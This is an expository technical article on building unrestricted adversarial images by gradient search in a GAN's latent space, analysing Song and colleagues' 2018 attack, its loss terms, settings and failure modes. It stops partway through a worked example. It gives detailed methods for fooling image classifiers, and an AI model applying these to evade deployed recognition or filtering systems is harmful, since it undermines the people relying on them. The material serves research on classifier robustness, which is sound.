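# Adversarial images from a GAN's latent space, and why they drift off the image manifold

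## What is an unrestricted adversarial image, and why use a GAN to make one?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In image recognition, the familiar kind is a photograph with a faint pattern of noise added. People see the same photograph, but the model gives it a different label. An unrestricted adversarial image need not start from a photograph. It is any image that people can label and the model labels wrongly, however the attacker made it. One way to make such an image is with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learn to produce realistic pictures from random numbers. The attacker searches for numbers that the GAN turns into a picture the model gets wrong. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) set out the standard version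 of this search. Some of the images it finds are what the attacker wanted, but others show the wrong object or no recognizable object at all.

### Small changes to existing images

A classifier f is a function that takes an image, represented as an array of numbers, and outputs one label from a fixed list. For example, a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set, has 28 by 28 grey pixels and is represented by 784 numbers. Most classifiers compute a confidence for every label and output the label with the highest confidence. An attacker with white-box access knows f completely, including its internal weights, and can compute its gradient, which measures how much each confidence would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and see the outputs. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong label and untargeted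 if any wrong label is enough.

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to an existing image whose size stays within a fixed limit ε. A common measure of size is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel. The fast gradient sign method, introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes one step, changing every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the classifier's error. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, one of the paper's digit networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD both to attack networks and to train more robust ones.

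The limit lets the attacker assume that the true label has not changed. The case for this is very strong for the smallest changes, because an ordinary digital image discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a change smaller than that should not alter what the picture shows. The case is weaker for a limit of 0.25 on MNIST. It relies on the fact that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits after such a change. In both cases the researcher copies the original's label onto the altered image without asking anyone to check it, which makes it easy to test an attack on thousands of images.

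Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that this limit describes many real attackers. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the audience will accept cropping or an odd border as long as the fight is watchable. Their list of possible rules for attackers ranges from changes that nobody could detect to inputs with no constraint at all. Between these extremes is an attacker who may submit any input with the right content, such as any picture of a cat. Song and colleagues considered roughly this kind of attacker. In their example, a vandal can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also make a new one, smaller or in another font, that people still recognise as a stop sign.

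### The two definitions

To make the difference exact, Song and colleagues introduce an oracle o, a function that stands for human judgement. Its domain O is the set of images that look realistic to people, and for each of them it gives the label that people would give. Let T be a set of test images from O. A perturbation-based adversarial example is then any member of

$$A_p = \{x \in O \mid \exists x' \in T:\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

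and an unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

$$A_u = \{x \in O \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

Under the first definition, an image x is adversarial if the classifier mislabels it but correctly labels a nearby test image x' that has the same true label. Under the second, people and the classifier only need to disagree about x's label.

$A_p$ is a subset of $A_u$, because every x in $A_p$ belongs to O and has o(x) different from f(x), which is all that $A_u$ requires. The converse is false if the classifier mislabels even one realistic image that has no suitable test image within ε of it. $A_u$ also includes ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong, because the definition does not require an attacker. It excludes static and abstract patterns, because the oracle has labels only for images in O.

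The definition of $A_p$ also requires o(x) = o(x'), which researchers take for granted when ε is small. Without a nearby test image, they have to ask people for o(x), so Song and colleagues paid crowdworkers to label the images they made. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) met the same problem when they designed a public contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders would submit classifiers that answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. An attacker would win with an image that every human judge assigned to one class and the classifier confidently assigned to the other. The plan capped each team at ten images a day because people had to look at every one.

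The two groups adopted the name at about the same time, though early drafts by Song and colleagues used "generative adversarial examples". Usage has since loosened. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies "unrestricted" to attacks that change an image's colour, rotation or style. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) is closer to the original meaning, in which the restriction comes from human cognition instead of a norm.

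### Searching pixels without a limit

An attacker who drops the pixel limit could still start from any array of pixels and take gradient steps until the classifier outputs the desired label. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used both gradient ascent and an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps the ones that raise the classifier's confidence. On MNIST, fewer than 50 generations of evolution produced images that look nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. A classifier for the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations of pixel-by-pixel evolution, its median confidence was only 21.59%, though it reached 99% or more for 45 classes.

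Nguyen and colleagues called these "fooling images". They show that the classifier behaves oddly, but they are not adversarial examples in either sense above, because people have no label for them and they fall outside O.

Another experiment in the same paper replaced independent pixels with an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used that type of encoding to breed pictures of recognisable things by picking the ones they liked. When the search instead selected images by the ImageNet classifier's confidence, the median confidence rose to 88.11%, but people who did not know the intended class still could not recognise the results. Some images did contain a characteristic feature of the class, such as the red stitching of a baseball on a white background. This matters for GANs because it shows that a source capable of producing recognisable images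 will not necessarily do so when a search rewards only the classifier's output.

### What a GAN adds

The attacker needs a source of images that mostly stays inside O and that comes with labels. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a contest between two networks. The generator G takes a latent vector z, which is a list of numbers, and turns it into an image. During training the latent vectors come at random from a fixed distribution, the prior, usually a standard normal, so that each number tends to lie near zero. The discriminator D takes an image, either a real one from the training data or one from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training solves

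$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when D gives real images a high probability, and the second is high when D gives generated images a low one. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. The inventors compared the pair to police and counterfeiters, each of whom improves because the other does. They also proved that with unlimited capacity, training ends with G reproducing the distribution of the real data exactly and D outputting ½ everywhere. Actual networks can represent only a limited family of distributions, so the proof does not guarantee this result in practice. Song and colleagues trained a later variant, the Wasserstein GAN, which is more stable and whose discriminator outputs a score instead of a probability.

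An attacker using a plain GAN can't choose what the picture shows. According to the technical history *Image Generation Models* (2026), the earliest remedy was to feed a class label to both networks. In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) fed the label y only to the generator and gave the discriminator a second output, the auxiliary classifier, which predicts the class from the image. This design is called AC-GAN. The two networks are still trained against each other on whether an image is real or generated, but both are also trained so that the auxiliary classifier recovers the right label. The generator therefore does better when an image requested as a 5 has the features by which the auxiliary classifier recognises a 5.

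How much this guarantees depends on the auxiliary classifier's training data. Odena and colleagues train it on both real and generated images, with the requested class as the correct label for each generated image, so a malformed 5 becomes a training example of a 5. The discriminator objective published by Song and colleagues has a class term only for real images, which avoids this particular problem.

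Conditioning can also fail on a large scale. Odena and colleagues trained 100 AC-GANs on ten ImageNet classes each, because quality dropped when one model had to cover more classes. A separately trained classifier assigned the requested class to 10.1% of their 128-by-128-pixel samples, against 81% of real photographs at the same resolution. People might have recognized more of the samples, but classifier error is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The attack by Song and colleagues used much easier datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, and faces sorted into female and male.

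If a perfect generator g(z, y) always gave a realistic image of class y, and could give every such image, its outputs would be exactly the set O. An attacker could then in principle list all unrestricted adversarial examples for f by finding every z and y for which f(g(z, y)) differs from y. The requested label replaces the oracle's during the search, so people label only the finished images. The class requested from the generator is the source class, and the wrong class that the attacker wants from f is the target class. Because the generator is differentiable, an attacker with white-box access to f can start from a random latent vector z and adjust it using gradients backpropagated from the classifier's output.

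### Natural adversarial examples

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already searched a GAN's latent space, but they started from a real image. They trained a third network, an inverter, to estimate which latent vector would reproduce a given image x. The attack samples latent vectors in a widening range around that estimate until one produces an image that f labels differently from x. It needs no gradients, only black-box access to f. They wanted adversarial examples that look like something a person might have written or photographed.

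The true label is less certain here than under a pixel limit. For pictures of churches and towers, the edits that changed the classifier's output from "church" to "tower" included sharpening the roof and narrowing the building. After enough of these edits, "tower" may be correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes small latent changes preserve the class, and that they had seen larger ones change it. They ran a pilot study with people on 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question. In 88% of answers, people said the result looked handwritten when the attack was on a weak classifier (90.45% accurate), compared with 71% for a stronger one (98.71%), which took larger moves in latent space to fool. Because the question was whether the image looked handwritten, the answers don't show whether people still saw the original digit.

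Song and colleagues give the generator a random starting point and a class label that specifies what to generate, so they have no original image to compare the result with.

### The image manifold and the generator's range

Nearly every way of filling a 28-by-28 grid with grey values looks like static. The images that look real and meaningful form a thin set within that space, called the image manifold ("manifold" is the mathematical word for a smooth surface of any dimension). *Security Matters*, a 2018 survey of the field by Li, Li and colleagues, uses MNIST as an example. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, but an encoding network can learn a surface of perhaps 10 or 50 dimensions within that space, and only points on the surface are sensible images.

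The generator's range is the set of all images it can output. The digit generator of Zhao and colleagues took 64 numbers as input, so its range has at most 64 dimensions, while pixel space has 784. Training brings the range close to the image manifold, but the two still differ. The range may lack some real images. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* raises this problem with an attack built on the image generator StyleGAN2, where the search has far fewer dimensions than pixel space and encoding a given photograph introduces errors. An attacker who generates images from scratch loses only variety when real images are missing from the range. The range may also contain images that are not on the manifold, and these are harmful because the search can land on them.

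A latent attack stays within the generator's range because every image it considers is an output of the generator. (One variant by Song and colleagues also adds a little pixel noise, so it leaves the range by that bounded amount.) An image from a latent attack is therefore off the image manifold only where the generator's range differs from the manifold. Papers often treat the two as the same. Zhao and colleagues describe their examples as lying on the data manifold, and *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) defines unrestricted adversarial examples as realistic new inputs that remain on the manifold of benign data. The 2026 paper also notes that later attacks have moved from GANs to diffusion models because these make better images. Either type of model keeps examples on the manifold only to the extent that its range matches the manifold.

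### Two ways to fail

If the generator is perfect, g(z, y) is in O for every z, and people label it y. A real generator can produce an image outside O or one that people give a different label.

If an image is clear but people see a class other than the source class, it is a label flip. It is still on the image manifold, but in the part that belongs to another class. If people cannot confidently assign the image to any class, it is an unrecognisable image, similar to the fooling images above, and it is off the manifold. If an image fools the classifier and people assign it to the source class, it is a human-confirmed success.

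A label flip can occur whether the classifier is right or wrong. Suppose the attacker requests a 5 and f outputs the target label, 3. If people also see a 3, the classifier is right and the image is not adversarial. If they see a clear 8, the classifier is wrong, and the image is an unrestricted adversarial example by the definition of $A_u$. Song and colleagues still score it as a failure, because they count only images that people assign to the source class, here 5.

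## How does the attack search the latent space?

Song and colleagues change only the latent vector z, leaving the generator and the attacked classifier f fixed. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves z a small step in the direction that most reduces a number called the loss. Their loss is low when f outputs the target class and z is still near its random starting point. A conference reviewer called the paper's machine-learning parts "fairly standard", and each component existed before 2018.

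The attacker needs white-box access to f and a trained AC-GAN. Song and colleagues trained their AC-GAN on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, because they assumed an attacker could collect many images. They trained their own classifiers on only the training images.

### The loss

Let $y_s$ be the source class and $y_t$ the target class. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{L}_0(z) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_1(z) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_2(z)$$

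$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} \max(0,\ d_i - \epsilon), \qquad d_i = |z_i - z_i^0|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$$

Here g(z, y_s) is the generated image, f(y | x) is the classifier's confidence that image x belongs to class y, and c(y | x) is the same quantity for the auxiliary classifier. The latent vector has m entries, z⁰ is its starting point, $d_i$ is the distance entry i has moved from its starting value, and ε is a small tolerance. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ relative to $\mathcal{L}_0$.

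$\mathcal{L}_0$ is zero when f's confidence in the target class is 1 and grows without limit as that confidence approaches zero. It continues to fall after f's prediction switches to the target class, from 0.51 at a confidence of 0.6 to 0.01 at 0.99. The search therefore keeps raising the confidence after it finds an image that fools f, until the steps run out.

$\mathcal{L}_1$ penalizes z for moving away from its starting point. Each entry can move by up to ε in either direction without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. Song and colleagues included this term mainly to get varied images. Random starting points give different images, so searches that stay close to them should also end at different images. They warned that without the term, every search for a given class might arrive at the same image. z can still leave the latent ball if $\mathcal{L}_0$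 falls by enough to outweigh the penalty.

$\mathcal{L}_2$ is low when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the source class. This term is useful only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If c classified every image as a 3 that f classified as a 3, then lowering $\mathcal{L}_0$ would raise $\mathcal{L}_2$ and the search would stall. Song and colleagues hypothesised that the two classifiers are "relatively uncorrelated", but did not measure this. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) also objected that the auxiliary classifier can assign an image to the source class even if the image doesn't look realistic to a person. They pointed to the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, which a network labels confidently but people can't identify. Because the auxiliary classifier is also a network, a search that rewards its confidence could find similar images.

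For an untargeted attack, $\mathcal{L}_0$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\max_{y \ne y_s} \log f(y \mid g(z, y_s)).$$

In an untargeted attack, the gradient raises the classifier's confidence in whichever wrong label currently scores highest, and that label can change during the search. For digits, any of the nine wrong labels counts as a success. Song and colleagues used this attack against two certified classifiers, one from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one from Kolter and Wong. A certified classifier comes with a proof that, for particular images, no pixel change below a stated size can produce any wrong label. Song and colleagues chose an untargeted attack to match what these proofs cover.

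### Algorithm 1

The full procedure, leaving out an optional pixel-noise term, is short:

1. Draw a starting point z⁰ from the standard normal prior and set z equal to it.
2. Repeat T times: generate the image g(z, y_s), compute the loss, and replace z with $z - \alpha\, \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial z$, where α is the step size.
3. Give the final image to f. If f outputs the target class, keep the image and stop. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.

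(The printed pseudocode has the last assignment backwards. Someone who copied it literally would never store a successful image, and the loop would run forever.)

Because of step 3, every image the procedure outputs fools f. The success rates that Song and colleagues report therefore measure the fraction of kept images in which people see the source class. Searches that end without fooling f add to the running time but don't count as failures, however many come before a success.

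When Wang and colleagues ran the attack themselves on a single graphics card, it took at least 2.5 minutes to make 1,000 MNIST images, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD. They attributed the difference to the repeated searches, but they also gave the latent attack 200 steps and PGD only 20, which must explain part of the gap. They reported success rates of 67.7% to 82.0% against four ordinarily trained MNIST classifiers. They did not explain how they counted successes, but Algorithm 1 with unlimited restarts would fool all four classifiers every time, so the figures probably include searches that failed or images that were no longer valid.

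Increasing the number of steps T can make the attack more effective but reduce image quality. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search with a newer generator, the part of the image model Stable Diffusion that turns a compressed code into a picture. Their attack starts from the code of a real photograph, and they tested it on classifiers other than the one that supplied the gradients. As they raised T from 50 to 200, the images fooled more of those classifiers but scored steadily worse on two standard measures of image quality.

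Shaar and colleagues also used a soft penalty of the same shape as $\mathcal{L}_1$, but applied it to pixels. The penalty is zero until a pixel differs from the original photograph by more than 16/255. They avoided a hard limit because clipping the pixels and encoding the picture again would disturb the code, and clipping the code would not correspond to any particular limit on pixels. Song and colleagues' limit applies to the latent vector itself, so they could have clipped each entry to within ε of its starting value, much as PGD does with pixels, but they chose the penalty instead.

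### How a pixel gradient becomes a latent gradient

A pixel attack needs the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_0$ with respect to the image x, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The latent attack needs the gradient with respect to z. The chain rule connects them:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_0}{\partial z} = J^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_0}{\partial x}, \qquad J_{ji} = \frac{\partial x_j}{\partial z_i}.$$

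$J$ is the generator's Jacobian, a table with one row for each pixel and one column for each latent entry. Column $i$ shows how the image changes when $z_i$ increases slightly. Multiplying the pixel gradient by $J^{\top}$ takes its dot product with each column. The dot product with column $i$ is how quickly the loss would change if the attacker changed only $z_i$.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the generator has one latent number, z, that brightens both pixels equally, so that $J^{\top} = (1, 1)$. Suppose also that the loss would fall fastest by brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same amount. The pixel gradient is then proportional to (−1, 1), so its product with $J^{\top}$ is zero and z does not move. A pixel attack would make that change, but this generator cannot produce it because it always changes both pixels equally.

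One step of size α changes the picture by approximately

$$\Delta x \approx -\alpha\, J J^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_0}{\partial x}.$$

Without the factor $JJ^{\top}$, this would be an ordinary pixel attack. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) examines the same factor in a privacy attack that searches a generator for pictures resembling a classifier's private training data. It describes $JJ^{\top}$ as an unnormalised projection. The factor removes every part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot produce from the current image, including much of the noise. It is unnormalised because it also stretches what remains, so a feature that changes quickly with z, such as the slant of a digit, moves further in one step than one that changes slowly.

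Shaar and colleagues' results fit this account. Across 100 photographs, their latent attack made smoother and broader changes than pixel attacks did, with less of the fine grain that looks like static. Some of that smoothness may have come from blurring the change to the code, which they did every ten steps.

The filter has no information about which images in the generator's range look like a 5 to a person.

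### One step on MNIST

In the targeted attack on MNIST, f was the network Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. Song and colleagues set λ₁ = 50, λ₂ = 0, ε = 0.1, α = 1 and T = 500. They adapted their generator from a design in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) that takes 128 latent numbers, so m is presumably 128.

At the starting point no entry has moved. Each term in $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the larger of −0.1 and 0, so the distance penalty is zero. $\mathcal{L}_2$ has no weight. Suppose f gives the target class a confidence of 0.01. Then

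$$\mathcal{L} = -\log 0.01 + 50 \times 0 + 0 \approx 4.6.$$

The gradient also comes entirely from $\mathcal{L}_0$, because $\mathcal{L}_1$ is flat within the tolerance. In a classifier that turns raw scores into confidences with the usual softmax function, the slope of $\mathcal{L}_0$ with respect to the target class's score is the confidence minus one. The slope is strong at this point, at −0.99, but shrinks to −0.1 when the confidence reaches 0.9. It passes back through f to the pixels, then through $J^{\top}$ to the 128 latent entries.

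If the resulting gradient for the first entry, $z_1$, is −0.3 and the step size is 1, $z_1$ rises by 0.3. This exceeds the tolerance by 0.2 and adds 50 × 0.2 / 128, or about 0.08, to the loss. From the next step on, the penalty adds 50/128, or about 0.39, to the slope for as long as $z_1$ stays outside the tolerance. If the slope from $\mathcal{L}_0$ remains −0.3, the total slope is about 0.09, so $z_1$ moves back by about 0.09 per step. After three such steps it is within the tolerance and the penalty is zero, so the following step moves it outside again. The algorithm updates all 128 entries at once in this way, and checks the output of f only after 500 steps.

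The settings for the other experiments differ a good deal. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and CelebA contains images of faces. The classifier for both was a ResNet (a common type of deep network) trained on adversarial examples. Where a cell has two values, the second is for the version with added pixel noise.

| Data and attacked classifier | Attack | λ₁ | λ₂ | ε | Pixel noise limit | Step size α | Steps T |
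|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry network | targeted | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 / 0.3 | 1 | 500 |
| MNIST, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | untargeted | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| MNIST, Kolter and Wong | untargeted | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| SVHN, ResNet | targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0 / 0.03 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 200 / 300 |
| CelebA, ResNet, female to male | targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 0 / 0.03 | 1 | 200 |
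| CelebA, ResNet, male to female | targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 / 0.03 | 0.1 | 200 |

λ₂ is zero in every MNIST row. Song and colleagues present a loss with three terms, but on MNIST they switched the auxiliary classifier off, and there the search used only two. Nothing in those runs checked whether the image still showed the source class. The attack relied on the label supplied to the generator and on z staying somewhere near its starting point. Song and colleagues give no reason for the choice. Wang and colleagues used the same division when they ran the attack for comparison, with λ₂ at 0 on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing pictures, and at 100 on CelebA.

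In the two CelebA rows, the tolerance is a hundred times larger for changing f's prediction from male to female than for the reverse, and the step size is ten times smaller. No principle in the paper predicts these differences, so Song and colleagues probably tuned the settings for each direction by hand.

The option names in the code that Song and colleagues released may confuse anyone who reruns the experiments. The code's instructions match the options to the published settings by order. By that order, `eps` is the latent tolerance and `z_eps` is the limit on pixel noise, although the names suggest the opposite.

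### Adding pixel noise

A second version of the attack lets the search adjust pixels directly, by a bounded amount. The generator becomes

$$g(z, \tau, y; \epsilon_{\text{attack}}) = g(z, y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau),$$

where τ has one entry for each pixel. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$, and τ needs no clipping. The search now minimises the same loss over z and τ together. The purpose is to extend the generator's range slightly, to images near the ones it can draw.

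Algorithm 1 draws the first τ from a standard normal distribution, so the picture has noise on it from the start. The median entry of |tanh(τ)| is then about 0.59, so with the MNIST limit of 0.3, half the pixels begin with a change of more than about 0.18. The algorithm also divides the gradient for τ by its length before each step, so τ moves the same distance at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. Song and colleagues say only that they found this effective.

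They assume that the noise is too small to affect what people see. This is plausible for SVHN and CelebA, where the limit is 0.03. The MNIST limit is ten times larger, the same as Wang and colleagues allowed PGD on MNIST. Noise that large amounts to a full pixel attack added to the latent search.

PGD on test images is nearly a special case of this version. Replace the AC-GAN with a lookup table: z is a whole number, and g(z, y) is the z-th test image of class y. Choose z⁰ at random, set λ₂ to zero, and let λ₁ grow without limit. Any other test image is at least one whole unit away from z⁰, which is more than the tolerance, so the penalty rules it out. With z fixed, the search can adjust only the noise:

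$$\min_{\tau}\ -\log f(y_t \mid x + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)).$$

The attack searches for the worst bounded change to a real image x. Ordinary PGD is similar, but it clips the change instead of using tanh.

### The linear account of why small moves are enough

Why should a fooling image exist so close to a random starting point? Song and colleagues adapt an explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for pixel attacks. Take a classifier with two classes whose answer depends on whether a score s(x) is positive or negative, and suppose that the score is approximately linear, s(x) ≈ w·x + b. An attacker who may change each of n pixels by at most ε does best to change every one by the full ε, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by

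$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, \bar{w}\, n,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight. No single pixel changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

For the latent attack, Song and colleagues assume that the score is approximately linear in the latent vector, s(g(z, y)) ≈ $w_g$·z + $b_g$. The same choice of signs shifts the score by about ε·m, where they have implicitly set the average weight to one.

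The explanation depends on that missing factor, the average latent weight. Suppose s is the logarithm of the odds, so that moving f from 1% confidence in the wrong class to 50% takes a shift in s of about 4.6. On MNIST, ε·m is 0.1 × 128 = 12.8, so an average weight of 0.36 would be enough. On SVHN, where ε is 0.01 and the generator follows the same design, the average weight would have to be 3.6. For the CelebA attack from female to male, it would have to be about 36, if that latent vector also has 128 entries. Song and colleagues did not measure these weights. The searches with small ε may instead have left the latent ball, which the soft penalty permits.

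The account also assumes an ideal generator, one that draws a legitimate image of class y for every z. This is the most important assumption because a large shift in the score shows only that f's answer has changed. If the generator is ideal, the image still shows class y, so f must be wrong. With a real generator, the score could also shift because the image no longer shows class y, in which case f is right. Song and colleagues treat imperfect generators separately, arguing that the generator is more robust than the classifier.

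They also assume that f labels g(z⁰, y) correctly for every starting point z⁰. Taken literally, that contradicts the conclusion, because the latent vector at the end of a successful search is itself a possible starting point. A looser reading, on which f is right about nearly all random draws, is hard to reconcile with an attack that often succeeds if one linear formula holds everywhere. Under the standard normal prior, the score's standard deviation across draws would equal the length of $w_g$. A move of at most ε per entry can shift the score by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{m}$ of these standard deviations, which is 1.13 with the MNIST settings. If moves that small fooled f from half of all starting points, f would have to mislabel about 13% of random draws without any attack. The slopes must therefore differ from place to place, so the account can hold only locally, around each starting point.

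Even local linearity is doubtful for ordinary networks. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method for dividing the straight line between two inputs into the exact pieces on which a network is linear. They applied it to lines between real images and versions altered by the fast gradient sign method. If the original explanation were exactly right, each pair would lie on a single piece, but the lines crossed many pieces and tended to cross more than lines in random directions did. The network's slope also varied along the lines, and the gradient at the real image differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average.

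Their tests were in pixel space, and a latent attack adds the generator's own curvature. But they found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples were closer to linear, with up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input. Song and colleagues attacked only classifiers that had some training of that kind. The attack does not depend on a straight path, because Algorithm 1 computes a new gradient at every step. Curvature does make the estimate of ε·m less reliable, because that estimate extends the slope at the starting point across the whole latent ball.

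## What does the limit around the starting point do?

The attack limits how far a latent vector can move from its starting point, but each search starts at a new random point. Every latent vector is within the allowed distance of some possible starting point, so the penalty doesn't exclude any part of the latent space. If the generator produces a malformed 5 at some z, a search that starts close enough to z can still reach it.

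Wang and colleagues describe the attack as adding a perturbation to the GAN's input noise. By that description, an "unrestricted" attack still limits the size of the change, but the limit applies to latent vectors instead of pixels. Unlike a pixel limit, which surrounds a real image with a known label, the latent limit surrounds a generated image that nobody has looked at. Song and colleagues expected a random draw to show the source class with high probability, so some draws may not.

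The stated reason for the penalty was variety, and it serves that purpose well. With 128 latent numbers, two independent starting points differ in each entry by a random amount with variance 2, so they typically lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 128} = 16$ apart. A search moves farthest from its starting point when every entry changes by the full tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1, that distance is $0.1 \times \sqrt{128} \approx 1.13$. Two searches that stay within that tolerance therefore usually end at least 13.7 apart. Their images should look different too, unless the generator produces nearly the same image at distant points.

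Song and colleagues argue separately that a small change to the latent vector is more likely to make the classifier err than to make the generator produce an image of the wrong class. Their argument assumes that no entry of the vector changes by more than ε. The penalty encourages this but does not enforce it.

### How hard the penalty pulls

The penalty is a hinge, so its contribution to the slope for entry i is either zero or a fixed amount:

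$$\lambda_1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_1}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d_i < \epsilon \\ \pm\,\lambda_1 / m & \text{if } d_i > \epsilon \end{cases}$$

where the sign always pulls the entry back towards its starting value. On MNIST and SVHN, where m is 128, the pull is 0.39 for λ₁ = 50 and 0.78 for λ₁ = 100. The CelebA generator follows a different design, so its m, and with it the pull, may differ.

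The penalty pulls an entry back with the same slope, λ₁/m, whether the entry is just outside the tolerance or far beyond it. If the rest of the loss pushes the entry outward with a steeper slope, the entry leaves the ball and keeps going until that slope falls to λ₁/m. If the outward slope is smaller, the entry stays at the edge, as it would with a hard limit.

A simplified case shows where such a search ends. Suppose there are two classes and the logarithm of the odds for the target class rises at the same rate w with every latent entry. If p is the classifier's confidence in the target class, the slope of $\mathcal{L}_0$ for each entry has size (1 − p)w. This shrinks as the attack succeeds. A search that has left the ball comes to rest where the two slopes balance, at

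$$p = 1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{m\,w}.$$

Suppose a search uses the SVHN settings, λ₁ = 100 and ε = 0.01, without the auxiliary classifier's term, and starts at p = 0.01 with w = 2. Moving all 128 entries by the full tolerance raises the log-odds by 2.56, which brings p to only 0.12. A hard ball would stop the search there, and the attack would fail. With the soft penalty, each entry still has an outward slope of about 1.8 at that point, more than twice the penalty's inward pull, so the search continues. It reaches p = 0.61, which fools the classifier, and each entry ends about 0.020 from its starting value, or twice the tolerance.

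If the tolerance ε is reduced to 0.001, the value for turning "female" into "male" on CelebA, and everything else stays the same, the search ends in the same place because ε does not appear in the formula for p. Each entry has then moved twenty times the tolerance. Once z is outside the ball, the weight λ₁, not ε, determines how far it goes.

With the MNIST settings of λ₁ = 50 and ε = 0.1, and the same initial confidence, any w above the 0.36 calculated earlier fools the classifier inside the ball. For w = 0.5, p has reached 0.86 when the entries reach the edge, and the outward slope has fallen to 0.07, well below the pull of 0.39, so this time the soft ball holds. In a real network the slopes differ between entries, so a few entries with steep slopes might leave while the rest stay inside. A lower initial confidence would also make leaving more likely.

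### Enforcing a hard ball

To enforce a hard limit, the attacker would use projection, clipping each entry after every gradient step as PGD does with pixels:

$$z_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(z_i,\ z_i^0 - \epsilon),\ z_i^0 + \epsilon\big).$$

The search cannot go past this limit, however steep the slope. It may therefore fail where the soft version would have found something, as in the SVHN example.

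Projection also works with any step size, whereas the penalty can overshoot. In the attack on the certified classifier by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, λ₁ was 100 and the step size was 10. With these settings as reported, the penalty alone would move an entry by 7.8 in one step. An entry 0.11 above its starting value would land 7.7 below it, and the next step would push it back up. Values that extreme almost never occur under a standard normal prior, and would probably ruin the picture. People recognised most of the digits from this attack, so the actual runs probably scaled the gradient in a way the paper doesn't mention, such as averaging the loss over a batch of images. Such scaling would shrink both slopes equally, so it would not change which entries leave the ball.

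*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) limits the movement by taking few steps. It attacks classifiers using StyleGAN, a generator whose internal "style" variables control the content and look of a picture and whose "noise" variables control fine detail. Each step changes every variable by a fixed amount, using only the sign of its gradient. The search stops as soon as the classifier is fooled, usually after 2 to 10 steps. With a style step of 0.004, ten steps can move a style variable by at most 0.04, so the step count sets a hard limit without a penalty or projection. Stopping early also avoids the extra movement that Song and colleagues' attack makes after fooling the classifier.

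### A small ball can contain only label flips

A hard ball limits the latent move exactly, but it may still fail to protect the label. A made-up case with two latent numbers and two pixels shows why. Let the generator draw the image

$$x = (z_1,\ 3z_2).$$
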